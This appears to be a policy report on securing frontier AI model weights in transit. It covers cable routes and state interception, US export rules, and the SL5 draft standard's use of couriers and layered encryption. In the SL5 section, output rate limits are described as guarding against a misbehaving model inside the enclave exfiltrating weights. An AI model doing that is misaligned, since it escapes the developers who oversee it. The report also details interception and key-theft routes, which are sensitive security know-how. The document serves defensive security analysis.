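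A long cable can land in a country without bringing all its traffic ashore there. Branching units, which are junctions on the seabed, divert some fibres or wavelengths to a landing station and let the rest continue. A checkpoint on an express channel from Fujairah to Egypt would pass Oman and Saudi Arabia on the seabed, out of reach of their carriers. If the channel stopped in Jeddah, the Saudi carrier could copy the checkpoint. A developer should therefore ask which channel its data will use and have the carrier commit to it in the lease.

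An express channel still passes through Egypt, because these cables come ashore on the Red Sea coast and continue over land to the Mediterranean, mostly on fibre belonging to Telecom Egypt, which is largely state-owned. Egypt's 2003 telecoms law requires operators to provide, at their own expense, the equipment and software that the armed forces and security services need to exercise their legal powers. The same article of the law bans the use of encryption equipment without those services' written consent. The ban probably does not affect a file encrypted in Abu Dhabi, but it could stop a developer from installing its own encryptor at an Egyptian station.

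The French magazine *L'Obs* reported in 2015 that the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, had been copying traffic from submarine cables since 2008 with help from carriers. The magazine's list of tapped cables included SEA-ME-WE 4 and IMEWE, which both connect Fujairah with Marseille. The French parliament gave this kind of surveillance an explicit legal basis later that year. According to a leaked document that *Der Spiegel* published in 2013, the NSA had broken into the network that manages SEA-ME-WE 4.

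From Marseille, a checkpoint could cross France and take Google's Dunant cable to Virginia. If the undersea segments used express channels, the only states with authority over buildings along the route would be the UAE, Egypt, France and the United States.

| Country | Landing or crossing operator | Documented interception |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | e&, du | in 2009 e&, then called Etisalat, sent BlackBerry customers an "update" that the phones' maker identified as surveillance software |
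| Oman | Omantel | GCHQ's station at Seeb |
| Saudi Arabia | Mobily for AAE-1, stc for several others | Mobily reportedly sought help in 2013 with intercepting encrypted messaging apps, which it denied |
| Egypt | Telecom Egypt | legal duty to equip the army and security services |
| France | Orange for SEA-ME-WE 4, IMEWE and Dunant | DGSE taps at Marseille |
| United States | Telxius for Dunant | NSA access to cables through AT&T and other carriers |
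| India | Tata Communications, Airtel, Jio | monitoring equipment that the government requires at landing stations |
| Singapore | Singtel and others | reported help for Australia in tapping an older cable, SEA-ME-WE 3 |

The table's entries for Egypt and India are legal or licensing duties, which show what a state can demand but not how often it does. The entries for France, Oman and Singapore rest on leaks and press reports about particular operations. In the UAE, the clearest evidence concerns the hacking of phones and computers. Reuters reported in 2019 that former NSA staff had helped the Emirati government hack dissidents and foreign officials in an operation called Project Raven. A state that could do this would probably have little difficulty installing a splitter in its own carrier's building.

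### East and overland

The route to the east passes India on the way to Singapore and then crosses the Pacific. Its length of more than 20,000 kilometres matters little for a file transfer. The choice of cable matters more, because SEA-ME-WE 5, which also lands at Fujairah, ends in Singapore, while AAE-1 continues to Hong Kong, the landing that American agencies rejected for the Pacific Light cable.

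Overland routes avoid both the Red Sea and Egypt. The Europe-Persia Express Gateway runs under the sea from Oman to Iran, then through Azerbaijan and Russia towards Frankfurt. Iran's state infrastructure company and Russia's Rostelecom were among its builders. Russian operators must install equipment called SORM, which gives the security service, the FSB, direct access to traffic. The European Court of Human Rights criticised this in 2015 because the FSB did not have to show operators a warrant. American developers are unlikely to choose a route through Iran while Iran is threatening their data centres, but a carrier short of capacity might still have a contract to use that route.

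Other land routes cross Iraq to Turkey, or Saudi Arabia and Jordan to the Mediterranean. Google routed its Blue and Raman cables through Jordan and Israel to bypass Egypt, although Raman still runs through the Red Sea. Land fibre also gives an eavesdropper more places to tap the line, because its amplifiers stand in huts about 80 kilometres apart, while amplifiers on the seabed are much harder to reach. A 3,000-kilometre line from Abu Dhabi to Istanbul would have nearly 40 of these huts, many in remote places.

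### Cable cuts and the war

The western route had failed twice in the two years before the war. In February 2024 three cables in the Red Sea, including AAE-1, broke, probably because the cargo ship *Rubymar* dragged its anchor across them after Houthi forces in Yemen hit the ship. Repairs took months, partly because repair ships needed permission to work in Yemeni waters. In September 2025 SEA-ME-WE 4 and IMEWE failed near Jeddah, probably because of another anchor. Users in the UAE noticed slower connections, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of delays while it rerouted traffic.

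In 2026 the danger spread to the Gulf end of the route. The Straits Times article describes damage to data centres, not cables, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. But repair ships cannot work safely under missile fire, so an ordinary anchor accident in the Gulf could now put a cable out of use for much longer.

Rerouting is the most important effect for interception. When cables in the Red Sea fail, carriers send traffic east, so a file that would normally pass through Egypt and France may cross India, Singapore or Hong Kong instead. Staff at a damaged site would need its backups urgently and would be under pressure to accept any route that still worked.

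### When an encrypted transfer is not an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most American export controls on commercial technology. Sending controlled technology abroad over a cable normally counts as an export, as shipping a machine does. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* makes an exception for encrypted technology and software that meet four conditions.

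| Condition | What it means for a checkpoint sent from Virginia to Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|
| The data are unclassified | true unless the government classifies the weights |
| End-to-end encryption | the file stays encrypted between the two ends, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it |
| Sound cryptography | the equipment meets the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successor and follows current NIST guidance on keys, or is at least as effective |
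| No intentional storage in a country in Group D:5 | the file does not rest in a state under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Iraq |

The legal definition of end-to-end encryption is looser than the usual one. Protection may begin and end at each party's "in-country security boundary", so inline network encryptors at the edges of the two sites would qualify, even though the weights would be readable on the networks inside. The boundary cannot span countries, so a company could not treat its worldwide private network as one protected space, as Google in effect did before MUSCULAR. A transfer does not meet the definition if each carrier encrypts only its own stretch and the data become readable in an Egyptian station.

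The condition on third parties matters for rented data centres. If a link relies on a cloud company's default encryption, the company holds the keys, and lawyers would have to decide whether it counts as a third party or a recipient. A developer that keeps the keys itself avoids this question.

Passing through a country does not count as storage there. BIS treats an export that crosses other countries as an export only to its destination, and access to a properly encrypted copy does not count as receiving the technology. A landing station in Hong Kong could therefore record a checkpoint encrypted this way without this legally being an export to China. American cable regulators assume that a hostile state will copy traffic at such a landing, while American export rules do not treat the copy as an export to that state if the encryption is good enough.

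Both approaches can be reasonable, since cable regulators have to consider customers who encrypt badly. The export rule's weakness is that it judges the encryption when the developer sends the file. A conventional elliptic-curve key exchange can satisfy current federal guidance, but a recording of the transfer may become readable later. Relay servers are a more immediate problem, because a transfer service that deliberately keeps an encrypted copy in Iraq, even for a few minutes, may break the rule's fourth condition.

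The exception covers the weights in transit but not their use in Abu Dhabi, because the file no longer meets the conditions once it is decrypted. Under the same BIS rules, handing over a key while knowing that it will release controlled technology requires the same permission as handing over the technology. A developer therefore cannot send G42 an encrypted model without a licence and then supply the key.

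American export rules hardly apply to checkpoints sent back to the United States. By definition, an export leaves the United States and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, so a checkpoint sent from Abu Dhabi to Virginia is neither. A copy sent from Abu Dhabi to a backup site in Spain would be a reexport.

### The rule on weights

The encryption exception matters only where a licence would otherwise be required. In January 2025 the Biden administration created such a requirement in the AI diffusion rule. National Law Review describes it as applying worldwide to the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations.

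The rule left a way for American weights to reach the UAE, even though the country was not on its list of favoured close allies. According to AGORA's archive copy, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies headquartered in the United States or a listed ally could send weights without an individual licence to their own operations in most other countries if the building met certain security conditions. OpenAI could have used this exception to send weights to Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not have received them under it because its headquarters are in the UAE.

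Those conditions included the federal government's security controls for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, an annual outside audit and staff vetting. Developers also had to keep weights on dedicated devices and limit the output rate of every interface with access to the weights. Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined function. For a 2 TB model, the threshold is about 1 megabit per second. A 400-gigabit transfer link is 400,000 times faster, so a developer would presumably have had to restrict it to a single task, such as accepting encrypted files from one known site.

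The rule's paragraph on security in transit was about chips. It required a chain of custody, protection against tampering and a report of any loss within 30 days. Its specific conditions for weights did not cover cable routes or landing states, so only the general federal controls on encrypting data applied to the link.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule legally remains in effect until Commerce finishes rescinding it. GAO also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

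BIS has not issued a replacement for the diffusion rule. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal rulemaking, reported in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) that BIS sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew it in March. The blog linked the draft to the planned replacement. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance. In practice, an American developer can now send weights to the UAE without obtaining a licence under the diffusion rule, though other controls on end uses and sanctioned parties still apply. A later administration could start enforcing the rule again, so a cautious developer would keep records showing that its transfers met the rule's conditions.

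Separate agreements now govern the Gulf projects. TMTPost's *OpenAI Announces First Stargate Global Project in UAE* quotes the Commerce Department's promise that the Abu Dhabi campus would meet "robust US security standards". The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. In November 2025 Commerce approved chip exports to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi AI company, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. These public commitments mainly concern who gets the chips and whether they are diverted. They set no published standard for the route a developer's weights take or for who may hold the encryption keys.

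### Whether encryption and American operators are enough

The dispute in Washington has also been mostly about China and chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* says that G42 once held stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance. It also cites an American intelligence allegation that G42 gave Huawei technology that the Chinese military later used to extend the range of its missiles. Many lawmakers and analysts therefore feared that model weights could reach China through Abu Dhabi. The think tank judged that opinion in Washington had clearly turned in favour of cooperation by the May 2025 agreement.

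Those who favour hosting weights in the Gulf have a good argument about the links. If OpenAI encrypts a checkpoint in Virginia and decrypts it only on servers that its own staff control, Emirati and Egyptian carriers handle data they cannot read. Carriers in France and Britain could not read it either, and those countries' intelligence services have a much better documented history of copying traffic from cables. Even the Biden administration's stricter rule would have accepted an American operator with strong security in the UAE. The Emirati government also has a strong reason not to steal weights, since the United States could cut off its chip supply if it discovered a theft.

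Encrypting the link doesn't fully protect a model when the same state has authority over the link and the site, because that state could tap the cable and also try to get the key. In Abu Dhabi, state-owned carriers run the fibre, a company controlled by the national security adviser builds the data centre, and the state can order people into both. American operators can vet their own employees, but they still depend on local guards, power and construction crews. Encryption on the route doesn't protect the key, which a server in the building must hold whenever a new model arrives, or the weights, which the chips hold afterwards.

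The main disagreement is therefore over whether a developer can protect a campus from its host state. RAND's 2024 warning about companies based in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home supports the sceptics here. The supporters have the better argument about the cable alone, if the developer uses a quantum-resistant key exchange and keeps the keys away from carriers and G42.

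A developer could keep frontier weights out of the UAE and still serve Emirati users. Light takes about 75 milliseconds to travel through 15,000 kilometres of fibre, so running the model in Virginia would add about 150 milliseconds to the round trip from Abu Dhabi, a small delay when an answer takes several seconds. The cables would then carry questions and answers instead of weights. This would protect the developer better but leave customers less protected, because Emirati ministries would have to send their sensitive data to servers under American authority.

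## A draft standard that replaces some links with couriers

Keeping frontier weights in the developer's home country protects them from a foreign host state, but a developer with several secure sites still has to move weights between them. The strictest published proposal for doing this appears to be the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, released as version 0.1 in March 2026. It allows most internal traffic to travel over encrypted links but prohibits direct connections between the isolated networks that hold a developer's most sensitive weights. It requires large files to be moved between those networks on encrypted disks.

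### The task force and its two networks

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and works with about 100 technical specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The people thanked in the draft include security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, and Eric Grosse, who ran Google's security engineering when the tap on its links became public. They do not necessarily endorse the draft. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware.

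The draft standard assumes RAND's most capable attacker, a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion to spend. It is meant mainly for companies whose models are close to automating AI research. Each company decides which of its models need this protection.

The draft describes two kinds of network. The wider SL5 network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, but it can span several sites, including offices in cities such as San Francisco. Thiergart said in a 2025 talk that a standard has to allow for several sites because leading engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The links between these sites would presumably still run over carriers' fibre.

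The weight enclaves are inside the wider network and contain every system that works directly on the most sensitive weights, including systems for training and for answering requests. Each enclave must be in a single building and run only code that the company has tested and signed. A company can have enclaves at several sites, but it may not connect them directly by network.

### What each control guards against

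Every link between sites in the wider network must pass through two inline network encryptors in series, made by different companies. The second encrypts the first's output again under its own key. If Juniper had made one of the boxes, the intruder who altered its random numbers would still have had to break the other company's encryption. The rule also limits the damage from a supplier that weakens its own product, as Crypto AG did. The NSA calls this principle the "Rule of Two" and applies it when it protects classified information with commercial equipment.

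Two boxes are much better than one only if they fail independently. The rule requires different manufacturers but not different algorithms. If both boxes use the same elliptic curve for key exchange, a single quantum computer could defeat both. Two manufacturers might also buy the same chip or use the same software library. A developer can reduce this risk by establishing keys differently in each box, for instance with ML-KEM in one and hand delivery in the other.

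Putting the boxes in series also makes the link less reliable. Encryptors for this purpose stop all traffic when they fail, because letting it through unencrypted would be worse. If each box is out of service 0.1% of the time, the pair blocks the link for about 17 hours a year. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for such boxes.

Both encryptors also need validation at Level 3 or higher, on a scale of four, under FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic equipment. A Level 3 device must detect someone opening its case and erase its keys, which guards against a thief who reaches it at a remote site. Validation is less useful against a flaw like Juniper's, because it confirms that a device uses approved methods, and Dual EC was an approved method when Juniper adopted it.

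It is also unclear whether Level 3 is enough against a state. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND and the security company Irregular, points out that FIPS 140-3 was not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope. The main alternative is a Type 1 device, which the NSA certifies for classified information. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1 the higher standard, but only the US government and its contractors have access to these devices. A European or Asian developer would also have to weigh the higher standard against the NSA's promotion of Dual EC.

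A third control requires any enclave traffic that leaves the secure area to run through a protected distribution system, which means hardened conduit or cabling with alarms. Ordinary rules for rooms that handle American intelligence require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft also requires it for encrypted traffic. This makes it harder for an eavesdropper to record encrypted data and keep it until they can decrypt it. A developer can build such a system between two buildings on a campus, but not across an ocean.

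Hardware at the enclave's boundary must also limit how fast data can leave. This guards against an intruder, a dishonest employee or a misbehaving model that is already inside, and it works even if nobody notices the theft. The draft lets each company choose its own limit. If a company wanted the theft of 2 TB to take a year, it would have to cap output at about 0.5 megabits per second. That is roughly 16,000 tokens of text a second, or the output of 300 copies of a model at about 50 tokens a second each.

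Such a limit would be tight for a company whose models do much of its research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or letting out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. Their approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, which becomes less true as compression improves. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model to a sixteenth of its size. If that worked on a frontier model, sending out the weights would take 23 days instead of a year.

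The limit also applies to the developer's own transfers. A 12 TB checkpoint would take six years to send at 0.5 megabits per second, so the draft requires companies to move anything over the limit on encrypted physical media.

Making an exception for faster, encrypted links between enclaves would undermine the limit. If an eavesdropper had recorded an encrypted checkpoint on such a link, an accomplice or malware inside the enclave that obtained the 32-byte key could send it out through the 0.5-megabit connection in half a millisecond. The limit protects the weights only if nobody outside already has an encrypted copy. This is probably the best argument for couriers, since a checkpoint on a disk in a locked case never crosses a cable where someone could record it.

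Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that the ban on direct links is necessary. In their draft, they ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections can be adequately secured against states, even with several validated encryptors in series. If they can't be, research sent between sites over the wider network is also at risk, because that network relies on the same encryptors. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart called algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than weights, since a few lines of code may be enough to help a rival. Limiting output does little to stop such a small amount of data from leaking.

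### What a day's delay does to training

Twelve terabytes a day averages 1.1 gigabits per second, more than the 0.84 that Google's newest version of DiLoCo needed in simulation. A courier can also carry far more than one checkpoint. Fifteen 30 TB disks would raise the average to about 42 gigabits per second, so capacity is not the difficulty.

The difficulty is that each exchange takes a day, which the table compares with the systems described earlier.

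| Use | Over a link | With a daily courier |
|---|---|---|
| Training with an exchange at every step | every few seconds | one step a day, so 100,000 steps take 274 years |
| INTELLECT-1's version of DiLoCo | an exchange every 38 minutes | about 3,800 steps between exchanges instead of 100 |
| Google's newest version of DiLoCo | the whole model every 24 steps | the whole model once a day |
| Reinforcement learning on distant machines, as in INTELLECT-2 | new weights arrive in about 14 minutes | machines work with weights at least a day old |
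| Backup of a 12 TB checkpoint | 4 minutes at 400 gigabits per second | a disaster costs up to about a day of training |
| Release of a finished 2 TB model | 40 seconds | the other site gets the model a day later |

Couriers are therefore a minor inconvenience for releases and a tolerable one for backups, but they rule out step-by-step training across sites. It is uncertain whether they would work for DiLoCo. When sites train separately on different text, their copies of the model diverge, and after thousands of steps the average of the copies may be worse than any of them. With one exchange a day, INTELLECT-1 would have had 42 exchanges in its 42 days instead of about 1,600, and its results don't show that the model would still have learned well.

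Thiergart and colleagues offer one speculative example, reinforcement learning in which sites synchronize their gradients once a day using physical media. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable candidate because most of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do alone. Its updates are very small, so copies at different sites may drift apart more slowly than in ordinary training. Nobody appears to have published a test at this interval.

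A day is also optimistic for a courier trip between continents. One hard disk writes about 250 megabytes a second, so copying 12 TB to it takes 13 hours, and reading it at the other end takes as long. Spreading the file over 15 disks cuts each step to under an hour, but a journey from Virginia to Abu Dhabi would still include a flight of about 13 hours, two airports and the checks at each site. A developer can send a new courier every day without waiting for the last one to arrive, which maintains the daily volume but doesn't shorten the delay.

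### The hard drives that went to Malaysia

At least one company has already moved AI training data and a finished model by hand, though for different reasons. The Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in early March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, and planned to train a model there and take it back to China.

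The 80 TB was the total for all 60 drives, or about 1.3 TB each. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* misread it as the capacity of each drive and arrived at 4.8 million gigabytes, 60 times too much. The engineers later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes, including the model's parameters. One of their drives could have held all of it. The weights were the valuable part of the cargo, and because they were much smaller than the data that had gone out, they were also the easiest part to hide, lose or steal.

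The company chose disks mainly because its engineers thought an internet transfer could take months. Sending 80 TB in three months requires only about 80 megabits per second. A developer with a 400-gigabit wavelength could send the same data in 27 minutes, so a developer with a dedicated link would not choose couriers for speed.

Engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data and the training program before the trip because they knew major changes would be hard once the data had left China. A developer that synchronizes sites by courier would face a milder version of this problem, since a mistake discovered at one site would take a day to correct at the other.

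The company went abroad because of American chip controls. According to Huang and Lin, the Malaysian data centre had asked the company to work through a Malaysian entity, which both thought might attract less scrutiny. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law, and that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian rules, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). Neither account suggests that anyone stopped the engineers or copied their drives, and neither mentions whether the company had encrypted the drives.

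### What can go wrong with a courier

The engineers worried about customs, so in March they divided the drives among four suitcases to avoid suspicion. On an earlier trip they had packed them all into one piece of luggage. Border officials can legally open a bag and keep what is inside, so a courier on an international route is exposed to the same kind of state authority that a developer fears at a cable landing station.

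The developer usually finds out about a seizure, unlike a tap. To copy the disks secretly, officials would have to keep them for a while, and the developer can detect this with tamper-evident seals and a strict timetable. But spreading a checkpoint over 15 disks also helps a thief, because 15 machines working in parallel could copy them all in under an hour.

Encryption matters as much on a disk as on a cable, and the safest arrangement keeps the key away from the courier. The sending site encrypts each shipment under a new key, which it releases over the wider network only after the receiving site has inspected the seals and confirmed delivery. If the disks disappear, the sender never releases the key, and border officials cannot force a courier to reveal a password the courier does not know. Someone who copied the disks unnoticed and recorded the message carrying the key could still decrypt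 the checkpoint after breaking the link's encryption, but both operations would have to succeed against the same shipment.

An infected disk can also carry malware into a network with no outside connections, which is how the Stuxnet worm is thought to have reached Iran's uranium centrifuges. The receiving enclave should accept only files with a valid digital signature from the sending enclave, and should not trust the disk's built-in software. Used disks are another risk, because a daily service leaves a growing pile of old checkpoints. Erasing each key at both sites after use makes the disks unreadable, but staff still have to account for them.

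Staffing may be the largest burden. The draft requires two authorized people to approve operations on the most sensitive weights, at least one of them from its highest level of vetting. It also requires two such people to be present in secure areas. If couriers also travel in pairs, four sites that exchange updates every day would need 12 one-way trips and 24 travellers a day. Each traveller could be targeted for bribery or blackmail. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help, and they have not settled how to screen non-US citizens and staff at foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

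### Encrypting from chip to chip

The draft is also meant to reduce the number of machines that handle readable weights. In a typical data centre, a server decrypts a checkpoint and passes the weights to its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the AI calculations, so an intruder who controls the server can read the weights. The draft calls for accelerators that receive the weights still encrypted and decrypt them only inside the chip.

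The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurements with a protected key, a process called attestation. The sender checks the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine and running approved software. The sender and the chip then agree on a session key, and the sender encrypts the weights so that only that chip can read them. Chips that work together use the same methods to authenticate one another and encrypt the traffic between them. The draft requires these protections inside an enclave, in addition to the courier rule.

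A developer could apply the same method between sites. If accelerators in Virginia encrypted a checkpoint for particular accelerators in Spain, the carriers and the servers, firewalls and edge encryptors at both ends would handle only encrypted data. Malware like that found on Cisco firewalls in 2025 would capture nothing useful. The session keys would also stay in the chips, where an intruder on the server could not copy them, which would further reduce the need for couriers.

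The hardware is not yet good enough for that. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's main processor for memory isolation and for checking code, and manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Most systems of this kind run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that this separates the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, so the customer trusts the processor's maker instead of the cloud company. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes an attack that defeats such protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia and can extract the key that Intel chips use for attestation. An attacker with that key could pose as a genuine chip and have the weights sent to them.

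Gekker and colleagues add that nobody built these environments to resist sustained attacks by the most capable states, and that most current work covers models answering users, with less on training and its intermediate checkpoints. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing on them, but think it is several years from production. It would also have to run as fast as a modern accelerator.

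These weaknesses support the objection that couriers slow research to close the route an attacker is least likely to choose, while adding people and disks that an attacker would rather target. Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential computing that running a model requires full access to its weights, so they must exist unencrypted somewhere at each site. If the link had two sound encryptors, a state with $1 billion would probably bribe an employee, tamper with a chip or break into a server before it tried to break both layers of encryption. The two leaks of leading models that RAND counted both began with people who had been given the files.

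Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society, whose priorities fit this view. The leaders ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and the secure weight module eighth, and nothing in their top ten concerns links between sites. This is modest evidence, since a ranking of where progress is most needed may leave out link encryption because it already works fairly well.

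The objection is strong for ordinary commercial models, whose endpoints are far from SL5. It weakens as a company hardens its sites, since an attacker turns to the link once the buildings are hard to break into. It also depends on the link and the endpoint being separate routes, but the attacker described above combines them by recording the checkpoint on the cable and stealing only its key. The disagreement is therefore about whether a developer can be confident that the keys will never leak, even years later. A developer that erases session keys promptly and uses a quantum-resistant key exchange has good reason for that confidence against most attackers, but much less against the attacker in the draft standard.

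### What companies and the EU require

Company policies focus on weights in use. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to accelerators, that Anthropic has co-written a paper on confidential systems for running models, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework includes confidential computing for its highest-risk models. These measures would protect weights at both ends of a transfer, but as Gekker and colleagues describe them, none specifies how many encryptors a link needs, which key exchange it should use or which countries it may cross. Companies may have stricter unpublished rules.

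The EU addresses transit directly but in general terms. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Enforcement of the underlying duties starts on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, signatories must keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and must prevent unauthorised access to the weights in transport, at rest and in temporary storage. Including temporary storage would cover relay servers like those in INTELLECT-2, which a rule about links alone would miss. The code exempts models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

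| | Attacker | Rule for weights between sites |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million | prevent unauthorised access in transport and temporary storage |
| Published company policies | varies with the model's capabilities | mostly about weights in use |
| SL5 draft | about 1,000 people with years and up to $1 billion | no direct network links between enclaves, and encrypted disks for anything over the output limit |

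The difference in attackers matters more than the difference in wording. The code defines its "non-state external threats" almost exactly as RAND defines crime syndicates, but RAND lists interception of communication infrastructure only among the resources of state services. A developer could therefore secure its links well enough against the attackers named in the code without considering a tap at a landing station. Signatories also have to specify which attackers their measures are meant to stop, so a company can include states in its plan. A company that sends frontier weights abroad has good reason to include them.
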